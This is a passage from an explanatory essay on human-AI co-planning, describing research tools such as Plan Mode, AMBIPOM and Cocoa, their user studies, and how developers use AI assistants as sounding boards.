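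Ten or twenty seconds matter little in a decision about surgery but a great deal to someone who handles hundreds of insurance claims a day. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, warns that people may also prefer a simple recommendation because it takes less effort. Kornowicz offered bonuses of up to £6 for accuracy, but more than a third of the people with evaluative AI still left some of the evidence unopened.

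### Planning together

In co-planning, a person and an assistant work out a plan together before the assistant carries it out. *Magentic-UI* (2025) argues for this because the person may know how the task should be done or be better at planning it, and because seeing the plan early can reveal a misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, built a Plan Mode for an assistant that works in Excel spreadsheets. Someone who wants a household budget would use it like this:

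1. The assistant asks questions, for example about the period and sources of income. The user can skip any of them.
2. It writes a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps, which includes any assumption it has made about a skipped question.
3. The user edits the plan, perhaps by removing a category for debt payments and asking for a chart.
4. The assistant carries out the first few steps, and the user checks the spreadsheet before letting it continue.

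The researchers had 24 people use both Plan Mode and a version that started work immediately. The finished spreadsheets did not differ notably, although a study this small could miss a modest difference. With Plan Mode, people gave more of their requirements by answering questions at the start and fewer by asking for corrections later. They also rated it higher for creativity and collaboration. Planning seems to have changed when people did the work more than it changed the quality of the result, but they preferred it. People don't always want a ready answer, at least when they are making something for their own use.

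Plan Mode is closer to an instrument than the assistant in *Plan-Then-Execute*, because users can see part of the result and then change the rest of the plan. It also states its assumptions, which is useful. If the clinic's assistant had written "we assume that the lowest cost matters most", the manager might have noticed that the choice between March and April was still open. But Plan Mode still chooses the questions and writes the first plan, so it might never ask about something like the nurses' notes.

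If a user objects to one step of a plan in conversation, the assistant may rewrite the whole plan, including steps the user has already checked. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a program designed to prevent this. It displays the plan as a diagram and lets the user select one part for the assistant to rewrite, leaving the rest unchanged. The assistant receives only the selected part and its connections, so it may miss a conflict elsewhere in the plan. In a study with 13 people from an industrial research laboratory, participants combined written comments with direct edits, depending on the effort, control and risk each involved. All of them used language models at least daily, so less frequent users might find the diagram harder to manage.

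*Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) lets scientists and an AI agent share the work as well as the planning. The plan sits in the scientist's own document and shows who does each step. For example, a scientist could have the agent search for papers but judge their relevance personally. This arrangement is more diverse, in Woods's sense, than one in which the scientist only approves the agent's work.

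Some programmers get a similar effect without any special software. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026), one developer describes designing a system first and discussing it with an AI that isn't allowed to write code. The developer calls the AI "a kind of rubber duck", after programmers' habit of explaining a problem to a toy to find the mistake. The conversation helps even when the developer doesn't trust the answers. This is one of the clearest cases of an assistant used as an instrument, even though the same kind of model could have produced a finished design.

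Another developer reports that code based on one's own specification is "a lot less effort to review". This is plausible because whoever wrote the specification already knows what the code should do. But developers can misjudge how much a tool helps them. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Becker and colleagues in which experienced developers thought early-2025 AI tools had made them faster, when the tools had slowed them down.
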